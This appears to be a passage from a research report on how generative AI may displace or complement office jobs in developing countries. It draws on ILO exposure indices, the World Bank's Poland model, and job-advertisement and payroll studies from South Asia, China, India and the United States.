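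The estimates of how much people gain deserve little weight because two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. When AI complements workers in the simulation, wages and informal employment both rise, so informal earnings should rise too. Yet the paper's breakdown of household gains shows informal labour income lowering them by 0.38%.

### How easily AI replaces office workers

Nobody has directly estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues used indirect evidence, mainly measures of which occupations AI could affect, to choose a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Estimates for ordinary machinery are lower. Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7 in American manufacturing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8. At those values, cheaper AI would add formal jobs in the main version of the model. But software that writes a finished letter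 is probably a closer substitute for a clerk than a sewing machine is for a seamstress, who still has to operate it.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that if AI is a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall as firms install more of it. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, wages rise, although a larger share of income still goes to owners of capital.

Even a low elasticity of substitution would be only partly reassuring, because it measures how firms respond to prices when the set of tasks that machines can do stays the same. In the task model, automation enlarges that set and lowers labour's share whatever the elasticity. A fall in the price of an AI system can therefore have the opposite effect on clerks from an improvement that enables it to settle insurance claims.

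Montes-Rojas and colleagues also simulated a change closer to AI learning new tasks, in which firms rely more on AI even though its price has not fallen. Formal employment fell at both elasticities, though by less at 0.8. Informal employment fell too, because people had less money to spend. This resembles what happened to local services after Brazil's tariff cuts, and it suggests that informal work may not always take in people who lose formal jobs.

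### Poorer countries' cheap labour

Cheap labour has helped many countries attract factories and call centres. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could reverse those gains, because it tends to reduce demand for the labour and natural resources that developing countries sell, and lets a few firms, mostly in rich countries, capture the profits. Suppose an American insurer pays $20 to process a claim at home and $5 in Manila, a saving of $15. If software can process the claim anywhere for $1, Manila's advantage disappears, and the Philippines loses the job without getting the insurer's savings.

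The argument is strongest for work done for foreign customers. A clerk who issues building permits in Quezon City has no foreign employer who might move the work back to their own country, although the city government might still buy AI software to do it.

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) show that incomes in rich and poor countries can diverge even if poor countries lose no exports. They model AI as "robots", a kind of capital that substitutes closely for labour, and assume that the rich and the poor country differ only in overall productivity. The rich country has higher wages, so its firms already use more robots. If robots account for 10% of output in the rich country and 2% in the poor one, making robots 20% more productive raises output by about 2% in the rich country and 0.4% in the poor one.

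Investors then earn more in the rich country, so money flows there from the poor one, which Alonso and colleagues describe in the published version of the paper as capital moving "uphill". The poor country's GDP falls for a time. This would reduce J, the number of new formal jobs, even before local firms replaced any clerks. The poor country's loss may be permanent if robots replace only unskilled workers, because the goods it exports become cheaper. Office AI mostly replaces people with more schooling, so this result applies less well to it. By the same logic, office AI might favour countries whose exports depend on manual work.

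International Monetary Fund economists have reached similar conclusions with more detailed models. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) find that AI widens income gaps between countries, and that these gaps would probably persist even if poorer countries prepared better and had better access to data. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) find that much depends on whether AI makes technology cheaper to adopt or mainly helps people and firms that are already capable. Countries below a certain level of human capital are the most likely to fall behind. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that redistribution can ease the strain within countries but somewhat reduces efficiency. But these are mainly models of income, and a country can fall behind richer ones while its formal employment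 grows.

### The World Bank's model of Poland

The World Bank's MANAGE-AI model includes the sectors and occupations of a real country. It divides what firms use into "hardware", meaning physical labour and capital, and "software", meaning human thinking and AI. AI can replace people within the software group, while better software makes hardware more useful. AI therefore competes with an accountant but may benefit a bricklayer. In the model, AI can replace people at one rate and assist them at another, and these rates depend on the occupation.

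The model was first applied to Poland, where it projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.3% to 12.1% by 2035, according to the World Bank's *AI Could Boost Poland's Economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026). The size of the increase depends on how quickly firms invest and how well workers adapt.

How easily workers change jobs makes an even bigger difference to employment. The Polish news channel TVP World reports that Poland would be only 3,000 jobs short in 2035 if workers and new entrants can shift easily between sectors, but 341,000 short if they find it hard. The larger shortfall is about 2% of Polish employment. Even with easy movement, employment in finance and insurance is 24.8% lower than it would otherwise be, although finance is among the sectors whose output grows most. Construction gains jobs, so the favourable result depends on people filling them, and those people probably won't be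 former insurance clerks.

Poland is a high-income country, and most Polish workers have formal jobs and social insurance. In India or Mexico, a similar shortfall would mostly appear as informal work. Outsiders also cannot easily check the model yet. Gmyrek, an ILO economist who worked on the Polish study, wrote in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI* that a paper setting out the method was still to come, and that more than 50 countries already use the World Bank's basic version, so results for middle-income countries may follow.

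### Assumptions behind good and bad outcomes

The models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions.

| Assumption | Formal work tends to grow if | Formal work tends to shrink if |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing workers | AI mostly helps formal workers do their jobs | AI does whole jobs nearly as well as people |
| New tasks | they appear as fast as AI takes over old ones | they appear slowly or mostly in rich countries |
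| Savings from AI | they are large and people spend them locally | they are small or leave the country |
| Customers | firms can sell much more when costs fall | demand is mostly local and limited |
| Changing jobs | workers move easily between sectors | workers stay where jobs are disappearing |

These assumptions matter more for some workers than for others. Demand is less of a problem for an Indian software firm with global clients than for a provincial bank, but the software firm's clients can also buy AI directly. The pessimistic models may overestimate how readily firms adopt AI, since low wages give firms less reason to replace people, though this protection weakens every year as AI prices fall.

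For middle-income countries, the evidence is clearest on how easily workers change jobs, and it favours the pessimistic assumption. When tariff cuts eliminated formal jobs in Brazil, formal jobs in other regions and industries did not make up for them, so a model of Brazil would be more realistic with the low-mobility assumption used for Poland, at least for mid-career workers.

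## Measures of which jobs AI could do

To model how AI will affect employment, economists first need to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. For its model of Poland, the World Bank used an index that the ILO had built with NASK, a Polish government research institute. The index measures occupations' exposure to AI using lists of tasks and people's judgements about them, so it can show which jobs might change but not how many will disappear.

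### How the ILO built its index

The ILO published its first index in 2023, after asking the language model GPT-4 to score the tasks in the international list of occupations. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, rebuilt it with more detailed tasks and more human judgement. They started from Poland's official list of occupations, which divides 2,541 occupations into 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many tasks as the international list.

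Three language models first scored every task from 0 (AI cannot do it) to 1 (AI can do it without a person). Their scores differed a good deal, so the researchers chose 2,861 representative tasks and asked 1,640 working Poles to score them. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad group of occupations, such as clerical or factory work.

Half of the workers surveyed had never used generative AI, and 91.5% of the tasks were rated by people who did not do similar work. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore asked labour market specialists to check 608 of the tasks. They chose these specialists over AI engineers because engineers have tended to exaggerate what machines can do in real workplaces. The specialists cut the workers' score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised their score for drawing up a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.

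The researchers then gave both sets of scores to two language models, which proposed a final score for each task. The models' proposals were nearly identical, but this is weak evidence that the scores are right, because both models had seen the same human answers. An AI model then used the corrected scores as a guide to score the other Polish tasks and the tasks in the international list. People had scored only about a tenth of the Polish tasks directly.

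### Why the spread of scores matters

The index gives the average of each occupation's task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread around that average.

Suppose a data-entry clerk has five tasks that score 0.70, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60 for exposure to AI. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so software that can do one of the tasks can probably do the rest, and the employer has little reason to keep the clerk. An office manager's tasks might score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.33. AI can write the manager's letters and draft the budget, but someone still has to calm an angry tenant and show a new colleague around.

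The researchers sorted the more exposed occupations into four groups, called gradients. Gradient 4 has the highest averages and the smallest spread. It consists mainly of clerical jobs, with some specialised computer-based jobs such as insurance agent. Gradient 1 has low averages and a wide spread, and includes many drivers and sales workers. Gradients 3 and 4 suggest automation exposure, meaning AI is more likely to replace the worker than to help. Gradients 1 and 2 suggest augmentation exposure, meaning AI could help with part of a job that still needs a person.

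American data give some support to this way of dividing jobs. Demand for workers falls as the average exposure of their tasks rises, but increases as exposure varies more among those tasks. Workers in jobs with augmentation exposure can still lose them, though. If AI saves office managers half their time, a company with ten offices might keep five managers and have each run two offices.

### Who holds the exposed jobs

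*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied the index to 135 countries, which together have about two-thirds of the world's workers but do not include China. About 32% of jobs in high-income countries fall into one of the four gradients, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. The ILO's 2025 estimates were 34% for high-income countries, 25% for upper-middle-income, 20% for lower-middle-income and 11% for low-income. The gap between the two low-income estimates gives some idea of how uncertain the figures for poor countries are.

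Most of the difference in AI exposure between rich and poor countries is in automation exposure, because poor countries have few clerks and accountants. Augmentation exposure varies much less, since every country has shop assistants and drivers.

| Share of workers in jobs with automation exposure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 17% | 11% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 10% | 6% |
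| Low-income countries | under 3% | under 3% |

Women are more exposed than men in most countries, mainly because they hold more of the clerical jobs. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) combined the ILO's scores with employment figures for 141 countries and found that women were more exposed in 126 of the 138 countries where they could compare the two. The gap is wide in the Philippines, where women's jobs have an average score of 0.30 and men's 0.22. India and Pakistan are exceptions, because many working women there are in farming or family businesses.

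Young people are also more exposed. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 have jobs exposed to automation, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. Younger workers have more years of work ahead in which AI could affect their jobs, but also more time to change occupation.

Graduates are about equally exposed in low-income and high-income countries, where 32.5% and 37.7% of them, respectively, work in one of the four exposure gradients. Graduates in Senegal and Spain tend to do similar kinds of work, but Spain has far more of them. This is awkward for governments that rely on schooling to get people into better jobs, because graduates enter the occupations where AI can do the largest share of the work. Exposure also rises with household income. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth.

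Murugan and colleagues found that the share of white-collar workers accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. This is a useful check, but it is expected because the ILO's scores are highest for white-collar occupations, so a country's exposure in practice largely reflects its share of office jobs. Their index averages the scores and omits their spread, so it cannot separate automation from augmentation. In Burundi, the least exposed country, subsistence farmers account for nearly 70% of the country's total exposure because there are so many of them, even though their scores are very low.

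### Workers with and without the internet

Most AI tools require an internet connection. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only about 10% of the people who hold those jobs have internet access, so only about 1.2% of Malian workers have an exposed job and can use AI in it. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them have internet access.

The gap in internet access is smaller in most middle-income countries than in Mali, which is a low-income country. The Malian survey also dates from 2021 and recorded whether a household had internet access, so a bank clerk who went online only at work could count as offline. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, people without internet access hold 67 million of the roughly 442 million jobs with augmentation exposure, or 15%. The true share is probably higher because data on the poorest countries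 are thin, but most people whose work AI could assist are already online.

The people whose jobs AI could replace are even more likely to have internet access. Someone who enters invoices or updates customer records needs a computer, so the employer has already paid for one. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% have jobs with automation exposure, and 72% of that group have internet access. But many jobs with augmentation exposure don't involve a computer. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau do. The rest can't ask an AI tool to track their stock or suggest an answer to a customer.

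Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler conclude that AI's disruption may reach developing countries before its benefits do. This is plausible, but they infer it from who has internet access, and access only makes replacement possible. Low wages may still protect clerks in poor countries for a while, even though their offices have the equipment needed to replace them.

### Office jobs that may never appear

When today's rich countries were growing, their companies and governments hired large numbers of clerks. These jobs gave many women their first paid work outside the home and let young people start at the bottom of an organisation and work up. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which developing countries never create many of these jobs because firms buy software instead. The idea is similar to premature deindustrialisation, but applies to offices instead of factories.

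An index of existing jobs can't measure the loss of jobs that are never created. A growing insurance company in Dakar might, for example, hire five clerks over the next ten years instead of the 50 it would have hired without AI. Nobody loses a job and the country's measured exposure stays low, but 45 people who might have become clerks do something else. A country with very little exposure today could therefore still lose many future white-collar jobs.

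The bypass is a forecast by analogy, and it matters more for some countries than for others. Office and professional work makes up 61% of employment in the United States but only 14% in India, according to Murugan and colleagues, so most of the office jobs that India might have expected do not exist yet. Brazil already has a much larger share of its workers in offices, so the more immediate problem there is that they could lose their jobs. AI may also create some office jobs by making it cheaper to start a business, including for firms that could never have afforded an accountant or a marketing department.

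### A small share of jobs and a larger share of good ones

The World Bank (2026) used this research for the most widely quoted figures in its *World Development Report 2026*. It estimated that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimated that AI could make workers noticeably more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries.

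The 4.5% figure combines very different countries. Automation exposure is below 3% in low-income countries, but in upper-middle-income countries it is 10% for women and 6% for men, so exposure in a country like Mexico or Brazil is probably closer to 8%.

Even 4.5% of all jobs can be a large share of formal jobs, the ones people most want. Suppose 45 of every 100 workers have formal jobs, as in Mexico. If all the jobs at risk are formal, 4.5 jobs are 10% of formal employment, and eight are about 18%. The true shares are somewhat lower, because some bookkeepers and secretaries work informally. But much of the informal workforce consists of farmers, street vendors and domestic workers, and AI can do very little of their work, so they lower the national figure without reducing the risk to clerks.

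These jobs also account for a disproportionate share of income. Murugan and colleagues estimate that the 14% of Indian workers in office and professional jobs earn 30% of all wages. When such workers lose their pay, shops and restaurants lose customers, as happened in Brazil's harder-hit regions after the tariff cuts. The World Bank itself says that the few jobs at risk have "outsized importance", because knowledge-intensive services provide a growing share of middle-class jobs and are linked to other industries.

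Gains for the 16.2% don't cancel out losses for the 4.5%, because they are different people. A shop assistant who uses AI to manage stock may earn a little more, while a payroll clerk loses a salary and a pension. The shop assistant's gain is also less certain, since she needs an internet connection, a useful tool and customers with money to spend.

Many of the exposed jobs are in government. The World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks that AI could automate or augment than other sectors, particularly in poorer countries. Ministries may be slower than banks to dismiss clerks, but they can easily stop recruiting. That would hurt young people most, including the many Indian graduates who spend years preparing for government exams.

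### India's graduates and caste

In India, exposure to automation closely follows education. Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, matched three exposure indices, including the ILO's, to India's 2025 labour force survey. About 3.8% of all workers were in gradients 3 and 4, the jobs AI could most easily automate, compared with 16.6% of graduates. Roughly one worker in six is a graduate, so graduates probably hold about 70% of these jobs.

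Caste, an inherited social ranking, still affects who gets which job in India. Mishra compared the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, long-excluded groups that the government gives special recognition, with a reference group made up mostly of upper-caste families.

| Indian graduates with jobs, 2025 | In gradients 3 and 4 | In farm or elementary work |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly upper-caste group | 18.9% | 12.1% |
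| Scheduled Castes | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 12.5% | 32.0% |

Nearly a third of graduates from the Scheduled Tribes farm or do elementary work, such as labouring on building sites. Their exposure to AI is low because their degrees did not lead to office jobs, as they were meant to.

Mishra expects AI to widen the caste gap in earnings, because the more exposed occupations pay better and their workers stand to gain. On two of the three indices, salaried graduates earn about 20% more for each standard deviation of exposure. On the ILO's index, which focuses on automation, pay rises with exposure until about one standard deviation above the average occupation and then falls, because the most automatable jobs are clerical ones with middling pay. The prediction therefore depends on AI helping software developers and finance professionals more than it replaces them. If it mostly replaces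 them, upper-caste graduates will be the first to lose.

Even then, disadvantaged graduates might be affected, because laid-off software developers could compete with them for teaching jobs. Teaching employs about 11% of graduates in both the upper-caste group and the Scheduled Castes.

The study adds evidence that jobs exposed to AI are generally good jobs. It also shows that a country's exposure can look reassuringly low partly because employers have kept many qualified people out of those jobs.

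### Polish tasks in other countries

The ILO's index treats an accountant in Accra as doing the same tasks as an accountant in Warsaw. Most others treat workers elsewhere as doing the same tasks as Americans in the same occupation. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler checked this using surveys of adults' skills and work in 46 countries. Within the same occupation, people in poorer countries did less analysis and problem-solving and more routine or manual work. An office clerk in a poorer country may spend part of the day carrying files between desks, which a chatbot can't do.

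When they adjusted exposure for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking while Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that the usual figures overstate AI's influence in developing countries. If so, the 4.5% might be too high.

The direction of the adjustment is convincing, but its size is much less so. Many of the surveys in poorer countries took place between 2012 and 2016, covered only towns and cities, and asked questions that did not match those in richer countries. The researchers therefore estimated workers' tasks there from how much they used computers. Offices in Accra have probably bought many computers since then. The adjustment also leaves out routine cognitive tasks, such as following a fixed procedure to check a form, which are common in clerical jobs and fairly easy for AI. A clerk who does little analysis could be easier to replace, even though AI would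 be less useful to that clerk as an assistant.

### Changing tasks and actual use

The scores reflect what AI could do around the end of 2024, when the researchers collected them, and the models they used are now well out of date. Clerical jobs had the highest exposure in the 2023 index. By 2025, scores had also risen for some specialised professional and technical jobs, and AI has since become much better at doing long tasks without help. The published figures for office work are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Lists of existing tasks also leave out any new tasks that AI creates, so they show the possible losses more fully than the possible gains.

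A job's average score can mislead even when the score for each task is right. Murugan and colleagues cite research on jobs whose tasks depend on one another. If a loan officer must visit each borrower's shop before approving a loan, AI that prepares the paperwork in seconds may speed up lending only slightly. Other research suggests that pay depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If AI does the difficult part of a tax adviser's work, the job may remain, but the firm can give it to someone with less training and pay them less.

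Different indices largely agree. In Mishra's data, the correlations between the three rankings of Indian occupations ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, so the results are unlikely to depend on one team's choices. But all the indices estimate what AI could do by starting from descriptions of occupations in richer countries, so they share many of the same weaknesses.

Measures of what AI could do are also a poor guide to how much people use it. The World Bank reports that in April 2025 an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although exposure was only three times as high. Murugan and colleagues found that a country whose average exposure score was 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much use of Anthropic's AI model Claude per working-age person. Exposure therefore helps to predict where people use AI, but more exposed countries are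 also richer and better connected, and many people use Claude for things unrelated to their jobs. So the comparison can't show that exposure leads employers to adopt AI, or that they cut jobs when they do.

AI can also affect countries through jobs abroad. Money sent home by migrants equals about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of it comes from the United States, where exposure to AI is high. If some of those migrants lose their jobs to AI, their families will have less to spend, even if no employer in their home country uses it. The effect is probably smaller for migrants who build houses or clean offices, since AI can do little of that work.

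## Job advertisements and payroll records since 2022

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in an occupation, while job advertisements show month by month what employers were looking for. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have searched hundreds of millions of advertisements, and in some rich countries payroll records, for signs that firms want fewer workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

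### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Suppose an Indian job site carries 1,000 advertisements a month for call-centre agents and 1,000 for machine operators. Two years after ChatGPT's release, it carries 1,100 for agents and 1,450 for operators. Advertisements for agents have grown by 10%, but there are 24% fewer than if they had kept pace with those for operators. Most studies report the second kind of figure, so the number of advertisements may have grown even where a study reports a fall.

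The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) makes the comparison for hundreds of occupations at once, with an equation that is in essence

log(adsᵢₜ) = β × afterₜ × exposureᵢ + δᵢ + δₜ + error.

The variable adsᵢₜ is the number of advertisements for occupation i in month t. The term δᵢ accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and δₜ accounts for anything that affects all occupations in the same month, such as a recession. "After" is 1 in the months after November 2022 and 0 before. The coefficient β is the extra change in advertisements after ChatGPT's release for each additional unit of exposure.

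β measures AI's effect only if advertisements for exposed and unexposed jobs would have grown at the same rate without ChatGPT. Economists check whether the two groups grew alike before November 2022, but that can't rule out another shock at about the same time. There was one. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply from March 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Software developers have high exposure scores and often work for such firms or their suppliers, so demand for them would probably have lagged behind demand for electricians anyway.

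*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a study of 285 million American job advertisements by Liu, Wang and Yu, compares occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in how easily AI can replace the worker. Accountants and lawyers, for example, both do a lot of work that AI can help with, but a lawyer also has to appear in court and take responsibility for the advice. This comparison makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, which are less likely to explain a gap in advertisements between accountants and lawyers than one between developers and electricians.

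AI can also affect the comparison group. If a bank that saves money on clerks hires more guards, the gap exaggerates the loss of clerical jobs. The gap understates job losses if dismissed clerks eat out less and restaurants hire fewer cooks, because both groups then shrink. Like the Brazilian tariff studies, these comparisons can't show how many jobs a country lost in total.

### Results from 84 economies

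*Who Takes the Hit?* (Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu, 2026), a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, compares occupations in 84 economies, half of them high-income. It uses 555 million online job advertisements collected by the company Lightcast from the first quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2025. AMRO (2026), a research organisation that monitors East Asian economies, summarises the results. In high-income countries, advertisements for the half of occupations more replaceable by AI fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the rest, and the gap widened over time. The estimate controls for each occupation's exposure to AI and sensitivity to interest rates.

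In low- and middle-income countries, the fall was much smaller and not statistically significant, probably because firms there had adopted less AI. Displacement was larger in countries with higher incomes. Among countries with similar incomes, it was larger where people used more generative AI, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where digital services made up more of the trade.

India and the Philippines have several of these characteristics, so losses there may not show up in an average across 42 poorer economies. The World Bank also worries about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have tried to become regional exporters of services. It warns that the data do not fully represent poorer countries and that the effects may grow. The advertisement data end in mid-2025, and AI systems have since become able to do much longer tasks on their own. The data are therefore reasonable evidence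 that AI had not caused a general collapse in office hiring in poorer countries by then, but weak evidence about 2026.

### South Asia's office jobs

The World Bank's South Asian study used 28 million Lightcast job advertisements from August 2020 to February 2025. It scored each occupation for exposure to AI and for complementarity, meaning how far the work still needs a person because it involves things like face-to-face contact, responsibility or expert judgement. About 7% of South Asian jobs, such as those of secretaries and call-centre agents, have high exposure and low complementarity. Another 15%, such as those of doctors and teachers, are high in both.

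After ChatGPT's release, monthly advertisements for the office jobs most exposed to AI and least complementary to it fell by about 20% relative to other occupations (World Bank press release, 2025). Advertisements for the most exposed jobs without complementarity still grew by 41% on average, compared with 96% for the least exposed jobs. Demand for lawyers, architects and other exposed but complementary occupations kept pace with demand for less exposed ones.

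Employers cut back most on beginners and people without degrees. Advertisements that asked only for secondary schooling fell by 24% in an occupation fairly exposed to AI relative to a fairly unexposed one, while those that asked for a degree did not change. Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, but there was no such gap among senior jobs.

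The result for secondary-school leavers may be the most worrying for a country that relies on schooling, because the prospect of such jobs kept more girls in school in Jensen's trial near Delhi. Parents who can afford it may now have more reason to send a daughter to university.

How much of the 20% AI caused is uncertain, for three reasons.

- Advertisements for the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The number of machine operators and labourers in India certainly didn't. August 2020 was in the middle of the pandemic, and more employers of manual workers have probably started advertising online since. If factories moved online faster than call centres did, the gap would widen without any help from AI.
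- The fall in South Asia began immediately after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, where firms adopted the technology sooner, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, found that employers began shifting away from highly exposed jobs only after the third quarter of 2023, at about the time when versions of these tools for businesses arrived. Few Indian call centres can have replaced people with ChatGPT in early 2023.
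- The equation used for South Asia does not allow for interest rates, as the one for 84 economies does. Many Indian software and support firms have American clients, who were cutting their spending in 2023.

India's technology exports kept growing while hiring slowed, which a simple slump in foreign demand would not produce. AI also explains the contrast between complementary and replaceable jobs better than interest rates do. AI probably reduced demand for these jobs, but by less than 20% in the period the study covers.

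### Why the South Asian figures differ

The World Bank has also published a much smaller figure for South Asia. Its *World Development Report 2026* reports that generative AI reduced firms' job advertisements by 1.6%, and its *South Asia Economic Update* (2026) gives 1.5%, apparently from the same analysis. This research followed firms instead of occupations, covering 196,202 that had advertised jobs before ChatGPT's release. It compared a firm at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

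| What the World Bank compared | Relative fall in advertisements |
|---|---|
| Occupations: most exposed and easily replaced office jobs with other jobs | about 20% |
| Occupations: call-centre agents with machine operators | 24% |
| Firms: 75th with 25th percentile of exposure, all firms | 1.5% |
| Firms: same comparison, affiliates of multinationals | 3.2% |
| Firms: same comparison, suppliers to foreign companies | 1.5% |
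| Firms: same comparison, local firms | 1.1% |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Suppose a firm advertises 100 jobs a month, ten of them for call-centre agents. If it cuts those ten by 20%, its total falls by only 2%. If it also advertises for one more salesperson, the total falls by 1%. The more exposed firms did shift their hiring towards jobs that AI is less able to replace. The 20% therefore measures the risk to people in a few occupations, while the 1.5% measures the fall in hiring at the average exposed firm.

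The larger fall at multinational affiliates may have occurred because they have adopted AI faster than local firms, or because they can more easily move work to another country or back to headquarters. These affiliates and suppliers to foreign companies together post less than 8% of the advertisements, so the cuts at multinationals barely affect the average.

Foreign customers' use of AI may matter more than a supplier's own. The economists also studied 1,824 South Asian firms that had foreign customers before ChatGPT's release. Suppliers whose customers were at the 75th percentile of exposure reduced hiring by 10% relative to those whose customers were at the 25th. The fall was 12% among suppliers whose own work had low complementarity and not statistically significant among the others. A Bangalore payroll processor could lose work because its American client has bought AI software, even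 if the processor has bought none. Interest rates could again explain the fall instead, because the most exposed customers probably include many banks and technology companies.

The World Bank estimates a total loss of 200,000 advertised openings between November 2022 and March 2025, about 1.5% of the 13 million observed. But according to the accompanying note, AI affected only the most exposed quarter of firms, which post about 11% of openings. On that assumption, the loss would be about 21,000.

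The share of South Asian job advertisements that ask for AI skills rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, and these jobs paid about 28% more than similar ones. This is a weak sign of new employment, because a company that used to advertise for a software developer can now advertise for one who knows machine learning without hiring more people. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers account for 40% of the jobs requiring AI skills in low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank found that in early 2025 jobs requiring AI skills made up over five times as large a share of jobs in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

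### China

The World Bank describes a study of Chinese online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 that found "nontrivial" displacement by generative AI. The effect was greatest for entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers, particularly in larger and richer cities. China is an upper-middle-income country that has adopted AI quickly, so other developing countries could see similar displacement as they catch up. The effect on highly educated workers in China also qualifies the reassuring result for Indian graduates.

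ChatGPT's release is a less useful dividing line in China, because OpenAI did not offer the service there and Chinese chatbots reached the general public only in 2023. From 2021 the government also cracked down on private tutoring and internet companies, which had hired many graduates in big cities, and the property market slumped. These events hurt the same people, so they may account for some of the damage. The World Bank does not estimate the number of jobs lost.

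An earlier Chinese study, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe in their research review, covers all new job advertisements from September 2021 to August 2023. Only nine months of that period follow ChatGPT's release, too few to show much. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) measures job requirements and tasks monthly, using 750 million Chinese advertisements, which should make it easier to separate changes in the content of jobs from changes in their number.

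### Before ChatGPT

Indian office hiring was already responding to earlier kinds of AI, such as software that makes predictions from data. *AI and Services-Led Growth*, by Copestake and colleagues, uses advertisements from India's largest job site. According to the literature review in the World Bank's South Asian study, it covers 2010 to 2019 and finds that demand for AI skills in Indian services grew rapidly from 2016. As that demand grew, employers placed fewer advertisements for other jobs and offered lower wages. The effects were strongest in skilled occupations that involve analysis and communication.

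This makes it more plausible that generative AI would reduce hiring too, since it is much better at analysis and communication than the systems of 2016. But it also complicates studies that treat the months before November 2022 as a period without AI. If exposed jobs were already growing more slowly, the older technology caused some of the later gap.

Employment figures for a similar period look much more positive. The World Bank found that between 2012 and 2023, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, while the share of the least exposed sectors fell. It measured the change over roughly ten years, using the latest two years with suitable data for each country, so the figures cover at most about one year after ChatGPT's release. They mostly reflect people leaving farms, which have very low exposure, for towns and services.

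In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance contributed only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, before generative AI arrived. Any slowdown in these sectors both reduces J, the number of new formal jobs, and raises D, the number that AI displaces.

### The dispute over young workers in the United States

Payroll records, unlike job advertisements, show how many people employers have on staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) used American payroll records to follow workers in occupations exposed to AI, and their best-known finding concerns people aged 22 to 25. Wang and colleagues summarise the study as showing sizeable falls in employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to others, after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite similar evidence from Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) that online advertisements increasingly favour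 experienced workers over young ones.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the fall in entry-level hiring may come from the wider economy rather than from AI. In a slowdown, firms usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so people looking for a first job suffer most. Occupations highly exposed to AI are also common in technology and finance, where higher interest rates may have hurt hiring most. The Stanford lab behind the payroll study has since published a follow-up on interest rates and timing.

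*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares recent employment flows with earlier periods, using official American data available up to October 2026. This is a useful test because, if AI is to blame, young people in exposed jobs should be doing worse than they did in earlier slowdowns of similar depth. An April 2026 study of early-career hiring by Lee Tucker at the US Census Bureau also uses official data, so the debate no longer depends only on private payroll records.

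Danish research has found no effect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) examines how much job loss such findings could miss. If a study finds no change in clerical employment, with a margin of error of three percentage points either way, a country with two million clerks could have lost 60,000 clerical jobs without the study detecting it. That would be a serious loss for a country that adds only 105,000 formal jobs a year, as Mexico recently did.

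Wang and colleagues used an AI model to score the tasks in each of 9.4 million American advertisements for exposure to AI, instead of giving every job in an occupation the same score. After the third quarter of 2023, about 52% of the fall in average exposure came from employers advertising for different jobs, and about 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. A trainee accountant's post may therefore survive with different duties, and neither advertisement counts nor payroll records will show that change.

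Whatever the cause in the United States, the same pattern would be hard to see in India because unemployment among its youngest graduates had already been very high for decades before ChatGPT. But young people make up a much larger share of the job market there, so a hiring freeze that has mild effects in an older society could affect far more people in India.

### From advertisements to jobs

A 20% fall in advertisements means a much smaller percentage fall in jobs. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents and normally replaces the 300 who leave each year. If it hires 20% fewer, it takes on 240 people and ends the year with 940 agents, a 6% loss of jobs without any dismissals. If only 100 agents leave each year, the same fall in hiring removes 2% of jobs. If advertisements fall because fewer agents are leaving, the call centre may not have lost any jobs.

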